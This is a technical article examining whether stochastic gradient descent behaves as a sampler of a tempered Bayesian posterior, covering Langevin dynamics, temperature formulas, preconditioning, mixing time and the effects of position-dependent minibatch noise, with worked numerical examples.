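# Stochastic gradient descent as a sampler of the Bayesian posterior, and what slow mixing means for where training ends

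## Bayesian posteriors, temperature and sampling algorithms

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks, and most optimisers now in use are variants of it. It starts from random weights, measures the network's error on a small random batch of training examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds end at different weights. The final weights are therefore random, and one can ask whether their distribution can be written down and, if so, what it is.

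One proposal is that SGD samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that Bayesian statistics assigns to the weights given the data, or from a version of it at a different temperature. If this were right, results about the posterior would apply to trained networks. The posterior has a known formula, and singular learning theory, the branch of statistics for models with redundant parameters such as neural networks, describes where the posterior puts its probability and how well samples from it generalise. But almost nobody trains a large network by Bayesian inference. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that exact inference is computationally infeasible, that practitioners use local search such as SGD instead, and that there is little reason in advance to expect local search to favour the same solutions as the Bayesian theory.

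### From training loss to posterior

Write w for the full list of weights, n for the number of training examples, ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on example i, and L(w) for the average of the ℓᵢ. One step of SGD draws a minibatch of B examples and applies the update

w ← w − η × (average of ∇ℓᵢ(w) over the minibatch),

where η is the learning rate and ∇ denotes the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each weight. Averaged over all the minibatches SGD might have drawn, the minibatch gradient equals the full gradient ∇L(w). Each step is thus a step downhill on L plus an error of mean zero. If η shrinks on a suitable schedule, the errors average out and w settles at a minimum. If η stays constant they never do. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, describe the result: the weights march toward an optimum and then bounce around near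 it for as long as the run lasts.

Bayes' rule needs two ingredients. One is a prior p(w), a distribution over weights before any data. The other is a likelihood, the probability p(xᵢ | w) that the network with weights w gives to example i. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, ℓᵢ(w) = −log p(xᵢ | w), as the usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers is, multiplying the prior by the probability of every example gives

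p(w | data) ∝ p(w) × exp(−nL(w)).

The sign ∝ omits a normalising constant, an integral over all possible weights that nobody can compute for a network of realistic size. Minus the logarithm of this constant is the free energy. Because the exponent multiplies the average loss by the number of examples n, a gap of 0.001 in average loss between two weight settings becomes a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ in posterior density when n is a million.

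The tempered posterior divides the exponent by a temperature T:

p_T(w) ∝ p(w) × exp(−nL(w)/T).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Below 1 it is called cold, and the data count for more than they would under Bayes' rule. Above 1 it is called hot, and T = 2 has the same effect as counting each example as half. In a toy example, three possible parameters have losses 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the prior is uniform, and n = 20, so nL is 0, 2 and 4.

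| Temperature | Loss 0 | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| T = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| T = 5 | 47.2% | 31.6% | 21.2% |

The posterior concentrates on the parameters with the lowest loss as T falls to zero, and it approaches the prior as T grows without limit, because the data lose their influence.

The name "temperature" and the symbol T come from statistical physics, where a system in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings follows the Gibbs distribution, which is proportional to exp(−energy/T). With a uniform prior, the tempered posterior is the Gibbs distribution with energy nL(w). A non-uniform prior p(w) adds −T log p(w) to the energy.

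### Markov chains and mixing time

A distribution can be hard to sample from even when its formula is known, especially if the normalising constant is unknown. The standard solution is to use a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current state and fresh randomness. A distribution is stationary for the chain if a step leaves it unchanged, meaning that if the current state is a draw from the distribution, the next state is too. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods construct chains that have a chosen target as their stationary distribution.

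The Metropolis algorithm is the oldest of these. In the toy example at T = 1, it proposes one of the other two parameters at random. If the proposed parameter has a lower loss, the algorithm moves there. If the loss is higher, it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the two target probabilities, which for a move from loss 0 to loss 0.1 is e⁻², or about 0.135. The method is usable because the unknown constant cancels in this ratio. The distribution in the T = 1 row of the table is stationary because moves between each pair of parameters are equally frequent in both directions. A chain with that distribution moves from loss 0 to loss 0.1 on 0.867 × 0.5 × 0.135 of its steps, about 5.9%, and moves back on 0.117 × 0.5 × 1, also about 5.9%. The other pairs balance in the same way.

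Mixing time measures how quickly a chain approaches its stationary distribution, which the stationary distribution alone doesn't determine. University of Waterloo's *Random Walks, Mixing Time* gives the usual definition of the ε-mixing time as the smallest number of steps after which the chain is within total variation distance ε of its stationary distribution from any start. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the toy example, a chain that starts at loss 0.2 is at distance 0.98 from the stationary distribution. After one, two and three steps the distance is 0.38, 0.16 and 0.07. No other start is farther away after three steps, so the mixing time for ε = 0.1 is three.

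That is quick because the toy chain can propose any state from any other. With millions of weights, a random proposal like this would almost always give a useless network, so practical samplers take small steps and use the gradient to guide them.

### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is the simplest sampler of this kind: take a gradient step, then add Gaussian noise of the right size. With an even prior, in the letters used above, the update is

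w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2Tη/n) × ξ,

where ξ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers. In the limit of small η its stationary distribution is the Gibbs distribution exp(−nL(w)/T), up to normalisation. At a finite η there is a discretisation error, which an accept-or-reject test of the Metropolis kind can remove. The noise is small in absolute terms. With 50,000 examples, η = 0.01 and T = 1, each weight receives a random kick with a standard deviation of about 0.0006 per step.

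Each Langevin update needs the full gradient, which requires a pass over the whole dataset. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) replaces the full gradient with a minibatch gradient and keeps the added Gaussian noise. The resulting algorithm, SGLD, has two sources of randomness, the injected noise and the choice of minibatch. Only the injected noise has the size and shape that Langevin dynamics requires. However, its variance per step is proportional to the step size, while the variance from the minibatch is proportional to the square of the step size. The injected noise therefore eventually dominates if the step sizes shrink toward zero, slowly enough that their sum still diverges. The early part of a run then behaves like ordinary SGD and the later part like a posterior sampler.

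Welling and Teh tried this on a model with two parameters and two posterior modes, using 100 data points, minibatches of a single example and 10,000 passes through the data, and recovered the posterior accurately. They also estimated that once the injected noise dominates, SGLD needs on the order of n/B steps, or one pass through the data, to traverse a posterior. That estimate may not carry over to deep networks, because it takes the width of the posterior from the Fisher information, a measure of local curvature, and so covers movement within a single well-behaved mode but not between modes.

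Welling and Teh state that mixing slows as the steps shrink. Mandt and colleagues instead propose keeping the learning rate constant and injecting no noise, which speeds up mixing but gives a stationary distribution that only approximates the posterior.

Much recent theory models training as Langevin dynamics. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained with SGLD, which it describes as equivalent to sampling from the Bayesian posterior. SGLD here means full-batch gradient descent with weight decay and Gaussian noise, so there is no minibatch noise. The set-up does show where a prior can come from in ordinary training. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, acts as a Gaussian prior centred on zero. In this report's notation, the prior's variance is T/(nγ), where γ is the decay strength. Raising the temperature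 at a fixed weight decay therefore widens the prior as well as adding noise, whereas the tempered posterior defined above holds the prior fixed.

### Two meanings of "Gibbs sampler"

People sometimes shorten the claim that SGD samples a Gibbs distribution to "SGD is a Gibbs sampler," but strictly, "Gibbs sampler" is the name of a different algorithm.

In *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, Geman and Geman (1984) wanted to recover a clean picture from a noisy one. They wrote the posterior over clean pictures as a Gibbs distribution and sampled it by updating one pixel at a time. Each update of their Gibbs Sampler redraws the pixel's value from its conditional distribution given the pixels around it. They proved that if the sampler keeps returning to every pixel, the distribution of the whole picture converges to the posterior from any starting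 picture.

The same paper has an early and rather extreme example of how a convergence theorem may be little guide to running time. A companion theorem guarantees that the process finds the most probable picture if the temperature falls slowly enough. Geman and Geman calculate that, for 20,000 pixels, the guaranteed schedule would need e⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ pixel visits to cool to T = 0.5. In practice they cooled to that temperature in 300 to 1,000 sweeps of the image and got good restorations, although no theorem guaranteed those results.

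Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) write in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that SGD "is formally a Gibbs sampler". (Grokking is the delayed jump in test performance that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data.) They mean that SGD samples a Gibbs distribution, with a temperature controlled by the learning rate and the minibatch size. SGD does not use the Gibbs sampling algorithm, which redraws one coordinate at a time from its conditional distribution. It shifts all the weights at once by a small amount and never computes a conditional distribution. The paper's result also depends on simplifying the minibatch noise. Its appendix derives the Gibbs distribution either by setting the noise covariance to the identity matrix, which makes the noise equally strong in every direction and at every w, or by replacing the covariance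 with a fixed equilibrium value. Langevin dynamics has uniform noise by design, whereas the noise in SGD depends on the data and the network.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for treating a trained network as a posterior sample runs:

1. SGD with a constant learning rate has a stationary distribution.
2. Minibatch noise has the form that makes this stationary distribution a Gibbs distribution in the loss.
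3. The temperature of the Gibbs distribution can be matched to that of a posterior.
4. Training lasts long enough for the weights to reach the stationary distribution.

Therefore the trained network is a draw from a tempered posterior.

The existence of a stationary distribution is the best established of these. *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD* (2026) proves that, for SGD spread over several communicating clients, a small enough constant learning rate gives exactly one stationary distribution, which the chain approaches from any start. In practice, though, most code shuffles the data and works through it without repeats, so successive minibatches are not independent. *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) handles this by considering the weights only once per pass through the data, and shows that for a perturbed version of SGD these once-per-pass weights have a unique stationary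 distribution.

The stationary distribution of SGD is not always unique, though. *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) covers non-convex losses that separate into one term per weight. With these losses, weight space can contain several absorbing sets, regions that the chain never leaves once inside. Each has its own stationary distribution, any mixture of these is also stationary, and the starting point helps determine which one a run ends up with. This cannot happen with Langevin dynamics, because its Gaussian noise gives each step some chance, however small, of landing in any region. SGD on a finite dataset has only finitely many possible moves at each step, and all of them may be too short to leave an absorbing set.

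Most of the technical dispute is about the form of the noise. Mandt and colleagues obtain a Gaussian stationary distribution by assuming, among other things, constant Gaussian noise and a quadratic loss around the minimum. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) shows that at minima flatter than quadratic the stationary distribution is generally not Gaussian. This result alone is not an objection to premise 2, because the Gibbs distribution of a quartic loss is not Gaussian either. Premise 2 requires that probability follow the loss, whatever shape the loss has.

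Once premise 2 holds, matching the temperature is almost a matter of definition, because any distribution of the form exp(−cL(w)) is a tempered posterior with a uniform prior and T = n/c. The value of T and the implied prior matter more. A network drawn at T = 0.01 or T = 100 may have little in common with one drawn at T = 1, and the implied prior may not be one that anyone would have chosen.

Theories that begin from the stationary distribution make it easy to overlook how long training takes to reach it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. Its theory describes training as posterior sampling and then takes the noise to zero. If training time goes to infinity before the noise goes to zero, the weights end where the posterior puts its mass, but if the noise goes to zero first, gradient descent stops at whatever minimum lies downhill of the start, even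 one with little posterior mass. The theory agrees with networks trained without added noise in part because the experimenters filtered out runs that had got stuck at sub-optimal minima. Mandt and colleagues describe the distribution they derive as "quasi-stationary", meaning that it describes the weights around one deep local minimum. The time to escape from such a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it.

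## How minibatch noise can turn SGD into a posterior sampler

Unlike Langevin dynamics, plain SGD has no injected noise, only the noise from its minibatches. Mandt and colleagues worked out the effect of this noise near a minimum, first in outline in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016) and then at length in their 2017 paper. They treat the weights as a particle that the loss pulls toward the minimum while minibatch noise jostles it, and they derive an equation for how widely the particle spreads. Comparing this spread with the posterior's in each direction shows when SGD samples from the posterior.

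### The equation for the spread

Two matrices matter near the minimum, which we place at w = 0. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in each direction. The matrix C, the covariance of the per-example gradients, measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next.

The first of the derivation's four assumptions is that the minibatch gradient equals the true gradient plus Gaussian noise with covariance C/B. A minibatch gradient is an average over B examples, so the central limit theorem supports this if B is reasonably large and no small group of examples has enormous gradients. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) examined the gradient of one randomly chosen weight in a newly initialised network. The gradient's distribution had two peaks over single examples, but one peak and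 a slight skew over minibatches of 30. That is close enough to Gaussian for most purposes, though it is only one weight at one moment in training.

The second assumption is that C is the same everywhere the weights wander. This is reasonable if they stay close to the minimum, but it is an approximation even in linear regression, where C is a quadratic function of w. With these two assumptions an SGD step becomes

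w ← w − η∇L(w) + (η/√B) C^½ ξ,

where ξ is standard normal noise as before and C^½ is a matrix square root of C, which gives the noise its covariance.

Third, the steps must be small enough to pass for continuous motion. Counting time t in steps, the update turns into the stochastic differential equation

dw = −η∇L(w) dt + (η/√B) C^½ dW,

in which W is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of adding fresh Gaussian noise at every step. This demands that η times the largest curvature be well below 1. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) stresses that the continuous theory becomes invalid at large learning rates, and once η exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, even noiseless gradient descent diverges.

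The fourth assumption is that the loss is quadratic, L(w) = ½wᵀHw up to a constant, with positive curvature in every direction. A neural network's loss has no curvature in many directions, so it doesn't meet this assumption. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) instead model SGD near degenerate minima as diffusion through a porous medium, and still find that the local steady state, if one exists, is a tempered posterior.

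For a quadratic loss the gradient is Hw, and the equation becomes

dw = −ηHw dt + (η/√B) C^½ dW.

This is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of a particle on a spring in a noisy environment. Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum, so only its covariance Σ remains to be found. Per unit of time, the pull toward the minimum reduces the covariance by η(HΣ + ΣH) and the noise increases it by (η²/B)C. In the stationary state these amounts are equal, and dividing by η gives

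HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C.

Discrete steps add a term −ηHΣH to the left side of the equation. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the continuous equation as the small-η limit of the discrete one. In one dimension with curvature h, the exact formula in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives a variance 2/(2 − ηh) times the continuous-time value, which is half a percent larger at ηh = 0.01 and twice as large at ηh = 1.

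Now take a direction along one of the axes of the quadratic bowl, with curvature h and gradient noise of variance c. The equation gives SGD a variance of ηc/(2Bh) in this direction. A tempered posterior with a flat prior has variance T/(nh). The two are equal when

T = nηc/(2B).

The curvature cancels, leaving each direction with its own temperature, which depends on how noisy the gradient is in that direction.

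### Equal noise in every direction, and noise that follows the curvature

Suppose first that C = σ²I, meaning that the noise has variance σ² in every direction. Then every direction has the same temperature, and

Σ = (T/n)H⁻¹, with T = nησ²/(2B).

This covariance is exactly that of a tempered posterior. SGD's iterates spread more in directions where the loss is flat than where it is steep, in the same proportions as samples from the posterior. Under the four assumptions, no other form of noise produces this match. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites a more general result by Chaudhari and Soatto, that the stationary distribution follows the training loss if and only if the gradient noise is isotropic.

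Unfortunately there is a well-known reason to expect something else. Suppose that the model is well-specified, which means that some setting of the weights reproduces the process that generated the data, and that SGD is near that setting. Then C = H, up to sampling error, because both are equal to the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights. A weight that affects the predictions strongly has a steep loss and, for the same reason, a gradient that varies a lot between examples. Putting C = H into the equation gives

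Σ = (η/2B)I.

When the model is right, the stronger noise in steep directions exactly offsets the stronger pull toward the minimum, so the weights spread equally in all directions whatever the shape of the loss. The posterior has covariance H⁻¹/n, so its spread is equal in all directions only if H is proportional to the identity. Plain SGD therefore gets the shape of the posterior wrong, even though a correct model is normally the best case for Bayesian methods.

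A wrong model can fail in the opposite way. In an example from Mandt and colleagues' appendix, the parameter is the mean of some data and the loss is half the squared distance to each data point. H is then the identity, so the posterior is round, but C is the covariance of the data, so the SGD cloud is stretched in the same directions as the data.

### Two directions at different temperatures

A well-specified model with two weights might have H = C = diag(100, 1), with n = 1000 and B = 10. The loss is then a hundred times more curved in the first direction than in the second.

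| | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| SGD variance at η = 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Temperature at η = 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Temperature at η = 0.0004 | 2 | 0.02 |

At η = 0.01, the continuous-time approximation gives an SGD cloud about seven times as wide as the posterior in the steep direction and about 30% narrower in the flat one. Discretisation adds an error in the steep direction, where ηh = 1. The exact variance there is 0.001, twice the continuous-time value, and the true temperature is 100.

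Lowering the learning rate cools both directions by the same factor and leaves the ratio at 100. One can still look for the best compromise. Mandt and colleagues minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the stationary distribution to the posterior, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two coincide. For a model with d weights the best rate is

η* = 2Bd/(n × tr C),

where tr C, the trace, is the sum of the noise variances over all weights. This is the rate at which the temperatures average 1. Here it is about 0.0004, with temperatures of about 2 and 0.02. The divergence falls from 22.6 to 1.6 but cannot reach zero.

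The best learning rate also depends on the direction of the divergence. The version above is large mainly when SGD goes where the posterior has little probability. The reverse version is large mainly when SGD rarely visits places where the posterior has a lot, and in this example it is smallest at η = 0.0101, a rate about 25 times higher. At that rate the temperatures are about 50 and 0.5, as in the third row of the table. Mandt and colleagues don't use the reverse version because their formula for it requires H and Σ to share axes, which they rarely do in practice.

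### Repairing the shape

One learning rate cannot suit every direction, but a preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step, can give each direction its own rate. Under the four assumptions, SGD with the preconditioner (2B/n)C⁻¹ samples the posterior exactly, at T = 1 in every direction. In the example, the rate is 0.0002 in the steep direction and 0.02 in the flat one. This result holds for any C, whether or not the model is well-specified.

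C is hard to estimate, store and invert because it has d² entries, which is a trillion for a network with a million weights. It also has no inverse if there are more weights than training examples, because the gradients of n examples cannot vary in more than n directions. Mandt and colleagues assume that C has full rank and suggest adding a little artificial noise if it doesn't.

Keeping only the diagonal of C takes less computation. Common optimisers such as AdaGrad and RMSProp do something similar, but they divide by the square root of the diagonal entries, which only partly corrects the shape. With the best overall learning rate for this square-root scaling, the two temperatures in the example are about 1.8 and 0.18, a ratio of 10 instead of 100.

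When C = H, the average of the weights over one pass through the data also has approximately the posterior covariance, provided that the weights' correlation with their earlier positions fades in much less than a pass. In the example at η = 0.01, a pass takes 100 steps. The averages have a temperature of 0.99 in the steep direction but only 0.37 in the flat one, where the correlation also takes about 100 steps to fade. Mandt and colleagues also argue that, under their assumptions, no method that uses only stochastic gradients can produce independent posterior samples faster than about one per pass.

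### Tests on regression problems

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory by running SGD on three datasets. They used linear regression for wine ratings (4,898 examples, 11 features) and protein structures (45,730 examples, 8 features), and logistic regression for skin segmentation (245,057 examples, 3 features). The table gives the KL divergence between the posterior and the distribution of samples, both approximated by Gaussians. Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring is a sampler that combines preconditioning with added noise.

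| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Fisher scoring, diagonal | 12.8 | 0.864 | 597.4 |
| Fisher scoring, full | 0.8 | 0.005 | 1.3 |

The full preconditioner performs as the theory predicts. Part of the remaining divergence on the wine data is discretisation error, since a small dataset has a broad posterior and needs a larger learning rate to match it. The diagonal preconditioner helps much less, and on the skin data it does worse than a single rate. A single rate is a special case of a diagonal preconditioner, so optimal diagonal rates shouldn't do worse. Either the rule for choosing them or one of the assumptions must have failed on that dataset.

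Mandt and colleagues conclude that the preconditioner matters more than the artificial noise. Their results support this for the preconditioned methods, where adding noise changes little, but not for methods without preconditioning. SGLD was far closer to the posterior than plain SGD on the wine and protein data, although the two ran at different learning rates.

On these convex problems, which have at most 11 features, the measured covariance agreed well with the predicted one, so the equation looks sound where its assumptions hold. These results don't test whether the assumptions hold in a neural network.

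### Natural gradient descent

Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, with the aim of making progress independent of how the model is parameterised. For a well-specified model near its optimum the Fisher information equals C, so this is also the preconditioner that repairs the shape. Smith, Duckworth and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space*, proved that minibatch natural gradient descent samples a tempered posterior near local minima, at temperature

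T = (ηn/2B)(1 − B/n).

The last factor comes from drawing the minibatch without replacement, and it makes the noise zero when the batch is the whole dataset. The theorem requires a learning rate approaching zero, a batch size much larger than 1 and much smaller than n, and predictions on the training set that approach the true conditional distribution of the labels. A network that has memorised noisy labels does not meet the last condition.

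In a logistic regression with two inputs, 1,000 examples and η = 0.1, the formula gives T ≈ 1 at a batch size of 50, and the samples at that batch size matched a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. For networks, Smith and colleagues used a less direct test. If T = 1 is the right temperature, the averaged predictions of many sampled networks should have the lowest test loss there. They trained a network with 40 hidden units on 1,024 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each reduced to ten random features, with η = 1/8. The best batch size was 64 with 1,024 digits and 256 with 4,096, as the formula predicts. With 16,384 digits, the test loss was nearly flat around its minimum. The test loss of a convolutional network with 3,490 weights rose quickly once T exceeded about 1.

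This is decent evidence that the temperature formula is about right for natural gradient descent in small networks. It is weaker evidence that the samples follow the posterior, because other distributions could also have the best test loss at that batch size. The test loss was best at T = 1 for the average over many samples. Ordinary training produces a single sample, and for a single sample from the 40-unit network, the test loss got worse as the batch size fell.

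Even natural gradient descent does not sample a valid posterior away from minima, where the Fisher information changes with w. Smith and colleagues derived correction terms for this and proposed an optimiser, stochastic natural gradient descent, that includes them. Its stationary distribution has a built-in Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information. They used the uncorrected method in all their experiments.

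### A demonstration that looks better than it should

Plain SGD can look like an excellent posterior sampler on a favourable example. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, online notes by Gustav Delius, fits the mean and log standard deviation of a normal distribution to 200 draws from a standard normal, using minibatches of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1. Over 200,000 steps, the points SGD visits closely match the contours of the exact posterior.

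For this model the Fisher matrix is diag(1, 2), so the temperature formula nηc/(2B) gives T = 1 for the mean and T = 2 for the standard deviation. The cloud has the right width along the mean but is about 41% too wide along the standard deviation, which is easy to miss in a plot. A change of units would make the mismatch more obvious. If the data had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the Fisher matrix would be diag(100, 2), and the two temperatures would differ by a factor of 50 at any learning rate. SGD would also be unstable at the notes' learning rate of 0.1.

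The general argument in the notes has a gap at the same place. Delius first derives a round covariance from C = H (his printed formula omits a factor of η that reappears in the temperature). He then writes the stationary distribution as exp(−L(w)/T) with T = η/2B. But a round Gaussian with variance η/2B has density proportional to exp(−|w|²/2T), which depends only on the distance from the minimum, while exp(−L(w)/T) equals exp(−wᵀHw/2T) near the minimum. These agree only if H is the identity or, with a different T, a multiple of it. In the example of the steep and flat directions, moving 0.02 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.02 in the steep direction and by 0.0002 in the flat one, yet the round distribution gives both points the same density.

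### Why the temperature formulas differ

Published formulas for the temperature of SGD differ by factors of n, mostly because authors define the energy differently. If the energy is the total loss nL instead of the average loss L, the same distribution has a temperature n times higher.

| Formula | Source | Meaning | Value for the ordinary posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| η/2B | Delius | T in exp(−L/T) | 1/n |
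| ηn/2B | Smith and colleagues | T in exp(−nL/T) | 1 |
| ηn/B | Smith and Le | noise scale g, where T = gσ²/2 | 2/σ² |
| η/nB | Cullen and colleagues | a proportionality | not specified |

The first two are the same formula in different units, and both apply only when the noise is normalised. Natural gradient descent normalises the noise by dividing by the Fisher information. Plain SGD with isotropic noise needs an extra factor σ², which has to be measured. Smith and Le's noise scale is twice the second formula because Langevin noise has variance proportional to 2T.

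The formula η/nB is harder to reconcile with the derivation above. Cullen and colleagues define their loss as an average, so the derivation would give a temperature with no n in it, and switching to the total loss would multiply the temperature by n instead of dividing it. On a fixed dataset n is constant, so the temperature is still proportional to η/B, but the formula is unreliable for predicting what happens when the dataset grows.

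Many papers write only T ∝ η/B. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) presents this scaling and the corresponding Gibbs distribution as special cases that hold, for example, when the noise is approximately isotropic. Momentum, which adds a fraction m of the previous step to each new one, multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m). The common choice m = 0.9 makes the temperature ten times higher without changing the shape of the distribution.

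### The evidence argument

So far the question has been how SGD moves around one minimum. Smith and Le use the same analogy with Langevin dynamics to argue about which minimum it ends in. A posterior sampler that has run long enough is in any given basin with probability proportional to the total posterior probability of that basin, which they call its evidence. For a quadratic basin with minimum w₀ and curvatures h₁, …, h_d,

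−log(evidence) ≈ nL(w₀) + ½ Σᵢ log(nhᵢ/α),

where α is the inverse variance of a Gaussian prior, L includes the penalty from that prior, and the sum runs over all directions. The first term rewards depth and the second rewards breadth. Suppose that two basins are alike except that one is 100 times more curved in a single direction. The broader basin then has ten times the evidence, and at n = 1000 the sharper one would need an average loss lower by 0.0023 to make up for it.

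Smith and Le propose that minibatch noise drives SGD toward basins with high evidence. SGD stays in sharp minima if there is too little noise and cannot settle in deep ones if there is too much, so an intermediate batch size should generalise best. If the noise scale g = ηn/B is what matters, the best batch size should be proportional to η and to n.

"A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent" tested the prediction that test accuracy peaks at an intermediate batch size, using a network with 800 hidden units and, at first, 1,000 MNIST images. Accuracy did peak there. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and to the number of training images once there were more than about 20,000. It also grew with the momentum coefficient m as 1/(1 − m), as predicted.

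These results show that the noise scale matters for generalisation, but not that SGD visits basins in proportion to their evidence. Any theory in which the learning rate and the batch size act only through g would predict the same proportionalities. The claim about basins also requires isotropic, constant noise, which Smith and Le say minibatch noise is not, and enough time for SGD to move between basins. To support this claim, they cite experiments by others in which small batches led SGD away from sharp minima. In their own experiments, adding weight decay greatly reduced the advantage of small batches.

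### Does T = 1 need an implausible learning rate?

An estimate in the discussion of the forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* uses the isotropic formula to argue that something is missing from this picture. Setting T = 1 gives η = 2B/(nσ²). The estimate then assumes that σ², the noise variance per weight, is about 1/d in a well-normalised network with d weights, so that

η ≈ 2dB/n.

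This is the optimal learning rate of Mandt and colleagues with tr C = 1. For a language model with a billion weights, 20 billion training tokens and minibatches of 500,000 tokens, the formula gives a rate of 50,000, whereas typical rates for SGD are below 1. Such a rate would be stable only if no direction had a curvature above 0.00004. Plain SGD at any usual rate would therefore not sample this model's posterior at T = 1, as the estimate implies. At η = 0.1, the average temperature would be 0.000002.

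If the noise were isotropic, a smaller learning rate would just condition more strongly on low loss, as the person who made the estimate guesses it does. But if a single direction carried 1% of the total noise, its temperature at η = 0.1 would be 20. The run could then be far too hot in a few directions and extremely cold in nearly all the others.

The comparison with practice is also limited because large language models are rarely trained with plain SGD. The usual optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Under the earlier assumption about σ², and if noise dominates the minibatch gradient, that size is √(σ²/B), or about 0.00000004. A common Adam learning rate of 0.0003 then moves the weights as far as an SGD learning rate of about 6,700 would. The corresponding temperature is 0.13, and T = 1 would need an Adam learning rate of about 0.002,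 which is somewhat high but not unreasonable.

This calculation crudely assumes that Adam is a fixed preconditioner and that every weight is equally noisy. The guess for σ² is also uncertain, although a hundredfold error in it would change the Adam temperature only tenfold. The implausible learning rate is therefore good evidence against plain SGD as a T = 1 sampler for large models, but it is weak evidence about Adam, the optimiser that people use to train them.

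## What real minibatch noise does to the stationary distribution

The temperature formula T = nηc/(2B) assumes a single quadratic bowl with the same gradient noise everywhere. In a real network, the noise depends on the weights. Examples the network fits well usually have small gradients and add little noise, while badly fitted examples add a lot, so the noise can differ from one minimum to another. SGD then has no single temperature, and its stationary distribution need not follow the loss.

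### Position-dependent noise in one dimension

With a single weight, the stationary distribution has a simple formula for any loss and any noise. Let c(w) be the variance of the per-example gradients at w, and define the noise strength as

D(w) = ηc(w)/(2B).

This is the temperature formula divided by n, so D does the job that T/n does in a tempered posterior. If one unit of time is 1/η steps, the continuous-time equation for SGD becomes

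dw = −L′(w) dt + √(2D(w)) dW.

Two flows move the probability density p(w). The slope of the loss carries probability downhill at rate L′p, and the noise carries it from places where the product Dp is high to places where it is low, at rate (Dp)′. In a stationary state on a line the two must cancel at every point:

L′p + (Dp)′ = 0.

Writing q for Dp gives q′ = −(L′/D)q, which is easy to solve, and dividing the solution by D gives

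p(w) ∝ (1/D(w)) × exp(−∫ L′(w)/D(w) dw).

If D is constant, the integral is L/D and p is a Gibbs distribution. If D varies, p departs from the Gibbs form in two ways. The factor 1/D raises p where the noise is weak, because the weights stay there longer. The exponent divides the slope of the loss at each point by the noise there, so a given rise in loss lowers p by a larger factor where the noise is weak.

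Linear regression is a simple case. Its gradient noise grows with distance from the minimum, roughly as D = D₀ + D₂w². With a quadratic loss of curvature h, the formula gives

p(w) ∝ (D₀ + D₂w²)^(−1 − h/(2D₂)).

Near the minimum this distribution looks like a bell curve, but its tails fall only as a power of w, and its variance is infinite if D₂ is at least as large as h. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) gives an exact solution of this kind for one-dimensional regression. Because D₂ is proportional to η/B, a small learning rate makes the tails fall so steeply that the distribution is nearly Gaussian. That fits the good agreement Mandt and colleagues found on their regression problems.

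### Two wells with different noise

Varying noise matters more when the loss has several minima. For example, a loss might have two wells of equal curvature, separated by a hilltop at loss 1.0, with noise strength that is constant within each well up to the hilltop but differs between the wells.

| | Best well | Worse well |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the bottom | 0 | 0.4 |
| Climb to the hilltop | 1.0 | 0.6 |
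| Noise strength D | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Climb divided by D | 4 | 6 |

Going down from the hilltop, the exponential factor grows by e⁴ on the way into the best well and by e⁶ on the way into the worse one. The density at the bottom also has the factor 1/D, and the width of the distribution there is proportional to √D. The mass in a well is therefore proportional to exp(climb/D)/√D, and the ratio of the masses is

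√(0.25/0.1) × e² ≈ 1.58 × 7.39 ≈ 12.

The worse well holds about 12 times as much probability as the best one. If D were 0.25 everywhere, the best well would hold five times as much as the worse one.

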